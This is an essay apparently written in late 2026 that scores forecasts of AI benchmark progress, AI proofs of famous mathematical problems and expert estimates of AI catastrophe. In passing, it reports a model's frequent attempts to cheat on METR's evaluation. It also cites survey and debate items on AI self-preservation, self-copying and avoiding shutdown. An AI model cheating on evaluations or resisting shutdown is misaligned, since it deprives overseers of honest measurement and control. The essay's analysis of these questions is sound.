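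A commenter on the institute's post pointed out that the test set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers and the 14% forecast means about two. Before GPT-5.2, each of the top four models had solved one problem, but together they had solved three different ones. The jump from one to five exaggerates how much AI as a whole had improved, although the forecast was still too low.

The panel has also forecast the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task that an AI agent can complete with a given reliability, where length is the time a human expert needs. METR predicts that a model with an 80% time horizon of two hours will succeed four times out of five on software tasks that take an expert two hours.

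In April and May 2026, the median expert on the panel expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a measurement of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. According to figures from the Forecasting Research Institute, more than four fifths of the increase that experts expected by December had happened in under three weeks.

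The median expert predicted a time horizon of eight hours in 2030, and the median superforecaster predicted it in 2028. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight at the end of 2030 means doubling about once every three years. Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 50% time horizon doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. If the 80% time horizon doubles every seven months from the May measurement, it will reach eight hours in early 2027, so the panel's dates make sense only if progress slows sharply.

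Cotra, who works at METR, based her forecast on the trend and still thought she had been too cautious. In January 2026 the longest 50% time horizon was about five hours. Extrapolating the trend gave a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, which she raised to 24 in case progress had sped up. By March, METR's estimate for a newer model was already about 12 hours. However, the test contained so few long tasks that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true improvement could have been very small or very large.

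The measurement has since become even harder. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the result depended heavily on how it treated the model's frequent attempts to cheat. In November it released a new version of the measure with much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are getting harder to measure. The panel's forecast of 3.4 hours was almost certainly too low, since the figure was already 3.1 hours in May and progress continued, but it may be impossible to say exactly by how much.

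### Tests, products and money

Most groups, whether paid forecasters, specialists or superforecasters, underestimated how fast test scores would rise. The exceptions were the respondents to the 2025 survey, who were about right, and *AI 2027*, which predicted faster progress than occurred. Both forecasts came from people who expected human-level AI unusually soon. This could be a reason for planners to favour the fast end of expert opinion on test scores, but relying on whoever was right last time is risky when the record covers so few years.

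The misses are also less independent than they look. Improvements in language models caused the surprises on MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the programming tests, so a long list of underestimates may reflect only one or two developments that forecasters did not foresee. The scoring also exaggerates the size of the misses. A record score cannot fall, so when the record on MATH was 7%, a forecast of 12.7% could be at most about six points too high but as much as 87 points too low. This asymmetry explains why the big errors are underestimates, but it does not explain why underestimates are so common.

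Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed 69 resolved questions from a set Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. The pooled forecasts were too low on test scores and too high on computing power and the number of research papers. They were also slightly too high on economic measures, but the difference was not statistically significant. Overall, the forecasts showed no bias because the errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Some of the non-AI measures were poor guides to AI progress, such as the power of the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations.

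One likely reason for the difference is that companies can train AI directly on problems whose answers a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes rapid gains on such problems and weaker results where success depends on judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

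The same contrast appears in the newest models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Less than a year earlier, the best score on the benchmark in the 2025 survey was 40.7%. Yet when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, none met the standard expected of an employee. In August 2026 Cotra scored ten predictions she had made in January on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. AI was well ahead of her predictions in mathematics but far from able to organise a wedding for 100 guests. She estimated that overall progress was 30–50% faster than she had predicted, but noted that she had picked tasks that were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

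Even enthusiasts underestimated AI sales in 2025 by nearly half. This does not fully fit the account that AI improved mainly on tests, because customers should then have been slow to pay for it. Customers can evidently find a product worth buying long before it can replace an employee.

Trend extrapolation has worked better on a broad average than on single tests. Epoch AI combines many tests into a capability index, on which the top score was 154 in November 2025 and rising by 15.5 points a year. Continuing that trend for ten months gives about 167. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 166 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). One breakthrough can sharply raise the score on a single test, as Minerva did on MATH, but it moves an average of many tests much less.

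### From next year's test scores to human-level AI

The 2025 survey gives little support for using people's accuracy in forecasting test scores to decide whose forecasts of human-level AI to trust. Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to predict higher test scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Those who expected it later did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.39).

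Results like these can help a planner choose between two camps only if one camp thought them more likely than the other did:

odds after the results = odds before × (chance the first camp gave the results ÷ chance the second camp gave them)

If forecasters who expect HLMI early had given the observed test scores a 30% chance and those who expect it late had given them 10%, a planner who began with even odds should now favour the early group by three to one. If both groups forecast the scores equally well, the planner's odds should stay about the same. People with later dates for HLMI were just as accurate as people with a median date of 2030, so the test results don't favour either group's dates. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* suggests that, on a naive reading, the accuracy of the 2030 group means that HLMI is on track for 2030, but the same argument would put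 HLMI on track for the later dates too.

The two camps may agree about how quickly test scores will rise but disagree about what the tests measure. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, a founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that human-level AI is several decades away. Someone can hold that view and still expect test scores to rise quickly if they think the tests leave out most of what makes jobs difficult. Accurate forecasts of test scores, however many there were, would not settle that disagreement.

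The 2022 tournament is a reason to give specialists somewhat more weight on AI. They gave the four AI results between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios would favour the specialists by about 65 to one. If a single advance in language models caused all four, the evidence would favour them by only a factor of two to four. The second figure is probably closer to the truth.

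The Forecasting Research Institute found practically no correlation between individual participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views on long-term dangers, including human extinction. But there were few questions, most of them were not about AI, and the groups' scores were close together, so chance could easily have hidden a modest correlation.

More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. Specialists gave a 9% chance that Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, and superforecasters gave 1%. The result will favour the specialists by nine to one if he has, but if he has not, it will favour the superforecasters by only 0.99 to 0.91, or about 1.09 to one, which will give a planner almost no help in deciding which group's forecasts for later dates to believe.

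## AI and the famous unsolved problems of mathematics

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the solution to each of seven unsolved problems, known as the Millennium Prize Problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one. By then, several surveys had asked when AI would solve another or do something equally hard. AI did so in 2026, far earlier than most respondents had predicted.

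### The forecasts

In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when a machine, given a list of long-standing problems such as the Millennium problems, could solve one "without more input from humans". The respondents gave even odds that this would happen within 27 years, by 2050, the latest date for any of the survey's 39 tasks. They gave even odds that within 22 years a machine could routinely think of and prove theorems fit for the top journals.

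The 2050 date is three years later than the same survey's date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is supposed to cover every task. That is odd but not necessarily a contradiction. Mathematicians have been working on the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium problems, since 1859, so a machine could be better than them at every part of their job and still need years to prove it.

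Researchers apparently did not see ChatGPT as progress in mathematics. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier. Grace and colleagues also compared the two years' forecasts of when AI would prove journal-quality theorems. Among respondents who named years, the average changed by about a month, with an uncertainty of plus or minus seven years.

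In August and September 2025, LEAP asked its panel how likely AI was to "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium problem. The median expert gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave at least 50% and another quarter gave 10% or less. The quartiles for 2040 in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* are even further apart, at 30% and 81%. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers to the experts.

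The historical rate is a simple yardstick for these numbers. One solved problem in 25 years is 4% a year, which gives a 9% chance that anyone would solve another by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. The experts' first two figures are almost identical to those from the historical rate. Their forecast for the next five years is therefore about the same as that of someone who used this rate and knew nothing about AI except that mathematicians would be using it.

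In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the interviewer asked whether this question was harder than most because only one of the seven problems had been solved. The superforecaster said it hadn't felt harder, but only people's accuracy would show whether it was.

### What happened in 2026

September brought a resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, each solving a well-known open problem, according to Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*

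On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread out. The written explanation is more than 250,000 pages long. They also wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the Lean community has verified the Lean version.

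Few people expected this, even shortly before it happened. Häggström notes that days earlier the central estimate on Metaculus was 2035. About a month before that, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had suggested 2050. Tao knows the problem far better than most AI researchers, who know the machines far better than most mathematicians, but both kinds of expertise led to the same date.

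In papers dated 4 December, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) explains that the model constructed spaces that can be matched to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. The smooth conjecture is different from the original Poincaré conjecture, the only Millennium problem that mathematicians had previously solved.

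Also in December, the LessWrong user djbinder published *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), which counted how many of the 100 open problems mentioned most in mathematical papers had been resolved. Of these, 32 had been resolved in six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a year was four.

### How wrong a median of 2050 was

The AI researchers and the LEAP experts were right that AI would solve a problem of this kind. The researchers' predicted date was about 24 years too late, whereas the RAND panels' and fusion officials' dates were decades too early.

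But a median of 2050 does not mean that the researchers ruled out 2026. A rough way to estimate the chance they gave it is to assume that the solution was equally likely to come in any year, as long as it had not come already. With even odds after 27 years, the chance after *t* years is

F(*t*) = 1 − 0.5^(*t*/27)

which is 50% after 27 years and 7.4% after three. The assumption seems reasonable, because for HLMI, with a median of 24 years, the same rule gives 11% after four years and the survey's actual figure was 10%. A task counts as feasible up to a year before anyone does it, so the relevant chance may be the one for late 2025, about 5%.

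An event with a 7% chance is a surprise, but how much it should count against the survey depends, as with the rival camps on HLMI, on the chance that another forecast gave it. Suppose another forecaster in 2023 had put even odds at 2030. Replacing 27 with 7 in the formula gives her a 26% chance of a solution within three years. The likelihood ratio is

0.26 / 0.074 ≈ 3.5

A planner who had thought the survey's curve seven times as likely to be right as hers should now think it only twice as likely. That is a substantial change, but the planner should still favor the survey's curve. Even a forecaster who had been certain of 2026 would improve their odds against the survey by a factor of only about 13.5 (1/0.074).

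People who treated an early solution as practically impossible should lose much more credibility. If someone gave it 0.1% in 2023, the result now favors the survey over them by 74 to one. In an example from Mowshowitz, Claude was asked about a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a 40-day window. It put the chance at 0.05% and described anything above 0.5% as badly miscalibrated. Spreading out the Metaculus date of 2035 by the same rule gives about 0.8% for 40 days. The Metaculus forecasters were wrong by nine years, but they still gave the event about 17 times as much probability as Claude did. Mowshowitz points out that Claude's biggest mistake was not considering that someone might be asking because a proof had already been found.

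The LEAP forecasts can be scored directly if the Riemann proof counts as AI "substantially assisting", which it surely does. The median answers of 10%, 20% and 60% have Brier scores of 0.81, 0.64 and 0.16, an average of 0.54. The historical rate would have given 0.59, so the experts did only slightly better. But one proof settled all three forecasts, so the average is no more informative than a single score.

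The same caution applies to comparing experts within the panel. The proof now favors an expert who gave a 50% chance by 2030 over one who gave 10%, by a ratio of five to one. For 2040, it favors an expert who gave 81% over one who gave 30%, by 2.7 to one. Multiplying the two ratios would count the same proof twice.

### With or without human help

Whether a forecast has come true at all depends on its wording.

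| Question | Human help | Other conditions | Central forecast | Does the Riemann proof count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | None after the list of problems | Any long-standing problem, feasible within a year | 2050 | Not strictly |
| LEAP, 2025 | Allowed | A Millennium problem | 60% by 2040 | Yes |
| Metaculus, AI working independently | None | A Millennium problem, published in a peer-reviewed journal | June 2035 (as of November 2025) | No |
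| Metaculus, Riemann hypothesis | Irrelevant | None | 2035 (as of November 2026) | Yes |

By Alpöge's own account, quoted by Mowshowitz, he had Claude work with him on combining two quite different ideas from a simpler setting, and he guided the work to the right version of the real problem. Claude then "far outpaced" him near the finish. A strict reader of the 2023 question would call this more human input. OpenAI's result on the four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture fits the question better, if nobody steered the model. But a machine that needs a few good hints in 2026 will probably not need them for long, so it is hard to believe that the difference amounts to 24 years of progress.

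Requiring journal publication could delay a resolution for longer. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires a proof in a peer-reviewed journal, and no referee can read 250,000 pages. Alpöge expects other mathematicians to shorten the argument enormously. Until somebody does, a similar proof by an AI working alone could fail to count even if it were correct and checked by computer.

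LEAP's experts gave 60% by 2040, while the AI researchers in the earlier survey gave 50% by 2050. The earlier survey's question allowed no human help, so LEAP's looser wording may explain part of the gap. But LEAP's question was harder in another way, because the problem had to be one of six particular ones. LEAP's experts had also seen two more years of progress, so nobody can say how much of the difference came from the wording.

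In *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, isinlor (2020) asked Metaculus users how likely AI was to solve the next of these problems before people did. In November 2025, the 230 people who had answered put the chance at 38%. The typical forecaster there expected AI to solve such a problem eventually, but thought mathematicians would probably solve the next one first.

### Old answers on open platforms

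A survey records what people think on the day they answer. On an open platform such as Metaculus, people can change their forecasts whenever they like, but many never do. Mowshowitz says it is therefore slightly unfair to treat the 2035 date as what forecasters believed in November 2026. He assumes they really expected a somewhat earlier date, though nowhere near 2026.

Forecasts that are never updated can skew the median by many years. Suppose ten people predict in 2022 that a problem will be solved in 2045. By 2026, four of them have changed their forecast to 2029, and the other six have forgotten about the forecasting site. The unweighted median is still 2045, although everyone who has reconsidered the question recently says 2029. Giving newer forecasts more weight helps, but only if enough people return to update theirs.

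The estimate for the Riemann hypothesis was still in the 2040s in July 2026 but had moved to 2035 by November. A date that keeps moving in one direction suggests that forecasters are reacting too slowly, so a planner can reasonably guess that it will move further the same way.

Some of these forecasts also came from very few people. In early 2025, 14 forecasters on Metaculus gave a median of December 2033 for an AI working independently, with a 39% chance before 2030. When the question had 17 forecasters, the median was December 2035 and the chance before 2030 was 27%. With so few forecasters, three more can move the median back by two years even though AI has not become worse at mathematics.

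Betting real money does not necessarily make forecasts steadier. P versus NP is the Millennium problem that asks whether every puzzle whose answer is quick to check is also quick to solve. In November 2025, the Metaculus estimate, based on 21 forecasters, was that it would be solved in September 2072. After the Riemann proof, the chance a prediction market gave to a solution before 2028 jumped from 5% to more than 50% in about a week. Mowshowitz thinks the chance should have been above 5% before the jump, and that the market then overreacted. The market was also giving a 16% chance to a verified solution within 37 days.

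### Thirty-two problems and one cause

Counting every solved problem as separate evidence against the 2023 survey gives an absurd result. If each of the 32 problems in djbinder's count carried a likelihood ratio of 3.5, and the problems were independent, the combined ratio would be 3.5³², or more than 10¹⁷ to one, against a forecast that gave the first solution a 7% chance.

The problems are not independent, because the same few models solved many of them. Once a model can find and check very long arguments, it can attempt hundreds of problems in the same month. One solution can also lead directly to another. Alpöge's timeline for the Riemann proof begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends on 16 November, less than six weeks later. If a single advance in AI accounts for all 32, the right ratio is much closer to 3.5 than to 10¹⁷.

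The LEAP panel's forecast for the FrontierMath test probably came from the same mistake. The median expert expected AI to score 75% on the test's three easier tiers by 2030, but the best models had passed that score on the hardest tier by September 2026. Anyone who underestimated how fast AI would learn to do mathematics was bound to be wrong about both the test and the open problems.

The number of solved problems still helps explain why the forecasts failed. After the Riemann proof, some people suggested that the problem had been easier than anyone thought. Häggström considers this mostly wishful thinking, and the count supports him. One famous problem might have an unexpectedly easy solution, but it would be a strange coincidence if dozens did and were all solved in the same six months. A variation on the argument is that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which may need more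 searching than insight. But according to djbinder, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the 300 most-mentioned problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

A list of famous problems chosen only after AI had solved them would look impressive however many others AI had failed to solve. This objection doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians had singled it out in advance. In 2024 Andrew Sutherland of MIT used it as his example of what a frighteningly capable AI might do. The objection doesn't apply to the count of 32 either, because that count is out of a fixed list of a hundred problems, ranked by how often papers mention them.

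Trend extrapolation predicted the cost of solar panels better than the experts did, but it would not have helped with these problems. Fewer than 32 of the hundred had been solved in the 34 years up to 2025, so continuing that trend would have predicted less than half a solution in six months.

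## Catastrophic risk from AI: weighing practitioners, safety researchers and forecasters

The forecasts about famous mathematical problems were badly wrong, but a proof eventually settled them. If AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to check the forecasts, and until then people could keep disagreeing about whether it would. A planner judging the danger has to decide whom to believe, and the estimates differ widely. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's systems, puts it at practically zero.

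### What each group says

In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers about extinction in four ways. For one question, respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist and divide 100% probability among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of the worst. Of these, 38% gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance. Each respondent could also get one of three questions directly about extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Depending on the version, between 41% and 51% gave this at least a 10% chance.

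The typical respondent was less worried than these percentages may suggest. The median answer was 5% on two of the direct questions and 10% on the third, while a minority with high estimates raised the averages to between 14% and 19%.

The median was 10% for extinction caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, but 5% for extinction from AI in general. The first is only one way the second could happen, so it can't be more likely. The 2022 survey had the same contradiction. Different people answered the two questions, so no one contradicted themselves, but naming a cause probably made the danger easier to imagine.

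In the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 3% among 29 AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters, according to Rose Hadshar, who summarised the results with the Forecasting Research Institute. The newest estimates come from the institute's expert panel, LEAP. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers a survey from May and June 2026, in which experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe under slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030.

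| Who answered | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe loss of power, no date | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, because people cannot control AI | 10% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 (fewer than 5,000 people left) | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Catastrophe by 2100 (over 10% of people die within five years) | 12% |
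| Superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 2.13% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress is slow | 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress is rapid | 10% |

The last two figures each depend on a condition, as the dates in the 1976 fusion plan did. A planner who gives rapid progress a 30% chance and treats all other outcomes as slow progress gets an overall estimate of 4.4% (0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2%).

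Estimates also depend on what counts as a catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study from late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk, and outcomes such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses counted as catastrophes. The experts gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if business continued as usual. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be more than 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%.

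LEAP's experts were much less worried about a similar outcome, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. They gave it a 62% chance of happening by 2050 and, if it does, a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031, or about 16% overall for the earlier date. The two panels' answers are compatible only if the 18 risks overlap heavily, or if the Delphi experts counted slow losses that are not single events, such as those from unemployment.

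Wording may matter even more. According to Grace and colleagues, college graduates in one study gave estimates of AI extinction risk that differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was worded. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of some rare events. A Forecasting Research Institute staff member argued, in the discussion of the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, that wording would have less effect on experts, because most of them already had views, and on superforecasters, because they are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even an eightfold effect would be as large as the gap between the two groups in the tournament.

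### How safety researchers differ from other AI researchers

Large surveys seldom report safety researchers' answers separately. Field (2025) did this in a small survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and 111 took part. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average ratings for five of the statements are below. AGI here means an AI that is better at science and engineering research than the best people.

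| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

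The groups hardly differ on whether advanced AIs will try to preserve themselves, but they differ far more on whether people could still switch them off and whether today's methods lead to such systems.

The sample of safety researchers was tiny, however. Their averages are all multiples of one-seventh, such as 11/7 and 9/7, so they appear to come from seven people. Most of the safety researchers in the survey had been through the same fellowship in Cambridge. If one person had changed an answer from 5 to 2, the difference on self-preservation would have reversed. The differences on the first two statements are too large for one such change to reverse.

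Field also asked people how well they knew the main ideas of AI safety. One is instrumental convergence, the argument that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to protect itself and gather resources, because both help with most goals. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. People who knew it better were less likely to call the risks overstated. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with this research than from disagreement with it.

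The evidence for that is weak. The correlation was −0.23, which means that familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. It also does not establish the direction of cause, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Field had participants read a short text, in most cases a warning about AI or technology, and their opinions barely changed. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but it would probably have had some effect if ignorance were the main reason for scepticism.

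The safety researchers knew less than the others about some technical ideas in machine learning, so a practitioner could likewise argue that they may worry because they do not understand the systems well enough. Both explanations assume that the other side would agree if it knew more.

### Months of argument, little movement

Experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had four months and a financial incentive to persuade one another, but hardly anyone changed their mind about the risks. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence methodically, but less so if they were looking to confirm what they already thought. People can do that without being proved wrong when nobody will check the forecast for decades. In support, Karger and colleagues note that strong believers in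 AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years.

That pattern has a more innocent explanation, since someone who expects the danger to begin only when AI far surpasses people has no reason to make unusual forecasts for 2024. The format may also have discouraged people from changing their minds. One commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Participants recalled exchanging written comments with mostly anonymous teammates, and one said he often waited more than a week for a reply and had forgotten his own reasoning by then.

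In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and more contact between them. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of reading, discussion and video calls between 11 "concerned" specialists and 11 "sceptics", nine of whom were superforecasters. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of those six credited the new attention AI was getting from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4, so the sceptics' arguments did not account for all of the group's small shift.

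The institute examined four possible reasons for the disagreement. It found moderate evidence against the idea that the two sides had not engaged or had misunderstood each other. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

Different expectations for the next few years did not explain much either. Participants searched for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between their estimates from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

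An example from the institute shows why no single question could change estimates much more. A sceptic starts at 1% and finds a crux with a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, her estimate rises to 3.37%, and if it does not, it falls to 0.41%. The weighted average, 0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41%, equals her original 1%, as it must if she is consistent. This is a good crux by the project's standards, yet even if it happens and more than triples her estimate, she remains far below 20%.

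The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, such as a collapse in population or well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%. Much of their apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous is therefore about how soon it will be dangerous and which harms count.

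Superforecasters and AI experts would still disagree about the risk of extinction even if both expected AGI sooner. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 0.225%, or 1% if AGI arrives by 2070. AI experts put it at 2%, or 6% on the same assumption. The experts' estimate was about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and six times with it.

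The institute's last explanation for the disagreement was a difference in worldview. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived on most continents. The concerned group was also readier to trust an argument with many theoretical steps, while the sceptics wanted evidence of AI doing something dangerous. Forecasts for 2030 do not settle which starting point is better.

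### What a layperson can check

A planner is like a layperson faced with experts who disagree. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) lists five kinds of evidence such a person can use: the arguments on each side, agreement from other experts, assessments of the experts' competence (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their past record.

Laypeople can follow the main arguments about extinction, but they can't easily tell which are right. Sceptics in the tournament argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, that millions of people live in remote places an AI would have little reason to reach, and that people would defend themselves. The other side answered that an AI could use engineered diseases, nuclear weapons or attacks on supply chains, that it might want to prevent people from shutting it down, and that it might need to succeed only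 once. Since each side has an answer to the other, a planner can't choose between them by looking for unanswered objections. The arguments about remote populations also apply only to extinction. They are weak objections to the possibility of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, which is one reason all groups rate it as more likely.

Practitioners far outnumber the other two groups, but most of them hold a moderate position, giving extinction a small chance that is still too large to ignore. Agreement is much stronger on priorities than on probabilities. In the 2023 survey, 70% of AI researchers wanted society to give safety research more priority. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% called those risks overstated, so at least a fifth of participants must have agreed with both. When tournament participants divided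 a hypothetical extra $10,000 among threats to humanity, both experts and superforecasters gave the largest share to AI.

Credentials do not settle whose judgement to trust. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on neural networks. Hinton warns that AI could endanger civilisation, and Bengio said in 2023 that he saw a 20% chance of a catastrophic outcome, but LeCun dismisses the danger. The award was for technical work rather than forecasting. Superforecasters have a more relevant credential, a measured record of prediction, but they earned it on questions that resolved within about two years and did not concern the end of the world.

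### Who takes which job

People choose their work partly because of what they already believe, and this affects every group's average. Suppose 1,000 students finish degrees in AI, of whom 100 think AI has a 30% chance of causing extinction and 900 think it has a 1% chance. If 30 of the worried students and 9 of the others go into safety research, 77% of the new safety researchers will hold the 30% view, compared with 10% of the students. If AI companies hire 10 of the worried students and 300 of the others, only about 3% of their new staff will hold it. The sharp disagreement between these two groups comes entirely from who joined each one, since nobody has learned anything new since graduating.

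Audiences are self-selected too. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, organisers asked the audience almost the same question that Grace's team had asked AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the researchers.

The tournament's experts were also a skewed sample. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people consider AI one of the world's most serious problems, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The 2023 collaboration recruited its concerned participants through that movement and the staff of Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. This was reasonable because the institute wanted people who disagreed strongly, but the concerned group's 20% can't be assumed to represent the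 view of safety researchers in general.

The opinions of people who changed their minds after choosing a career are better evidence, because the choice can't explain their new opinion. Hinton and Bengio spent decades building AI before they began to warn about it. But this evidence also has a selection effect, because journalists are more likely to report on a famous AI builder who becomes alarmed than on a safety researcher who gradually stops worrying and leaves the field.

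Practitioners have a financial reason to understate the danger, because their salaries and shares depend on building AI. Safety researchers often depend on donors who think the danger is serious, which gives them a reason to overstate it. Superforecasters have the least at stake financially, though they may care about their reputation among other forecasters.

Courts tend to trust a statement more if it damages the person who makes it, and some leaders of AI companies have made statements that seem to meet this test. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which argues for such a treaty, quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI calling superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Elon Musk, who founded xAI, has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation, and has indicated that he builds it partly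 because others would do so anyway.

Warnings from people with a financial stake in AI are weaker evidence than they first appear, because saying that a product could end the world also implies that it will be extraordinarily powerful, which investors may like to hear. Still, it would be strange to discount safety researchers' warnings because of their interests while ignoring similar warnings from people who have billions of dollars at stake in AI's success.

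### Records on claims that someone can check

Participants' accuracy on the tournament's resolved questions had practically no correlation with their estimates of extinction risk. For questions about the distant future, the organisers instead tried reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for accurately predicting what the others will say. Those who did best at this gave lower estimates. The top fifth of the AI experts had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for all the AI experts.

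This result should carry little weight. The top fifth consisted of five people. Superforecasters beat the experts at reciprocal scoring only because they were better at predicting one another, and they are a small community who have discussed forecasts for years. Reciprocal scoring also rewards knowing what the crowd thinks, so it can't show when the crowd is wrong. In 1937, for example, the physicists who best understood why their colleagues thought a nucleus could not split would have scored highest.

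The scenario *AI 2027* is a better test of the most worried forecasters because it describes each stage on the way to a possible catastrophe. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within 2027. AI Futures Project calculates that this period would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 if progress continues at about 65% of the scenario's pace, as in 2025. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, it calculates that the period would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

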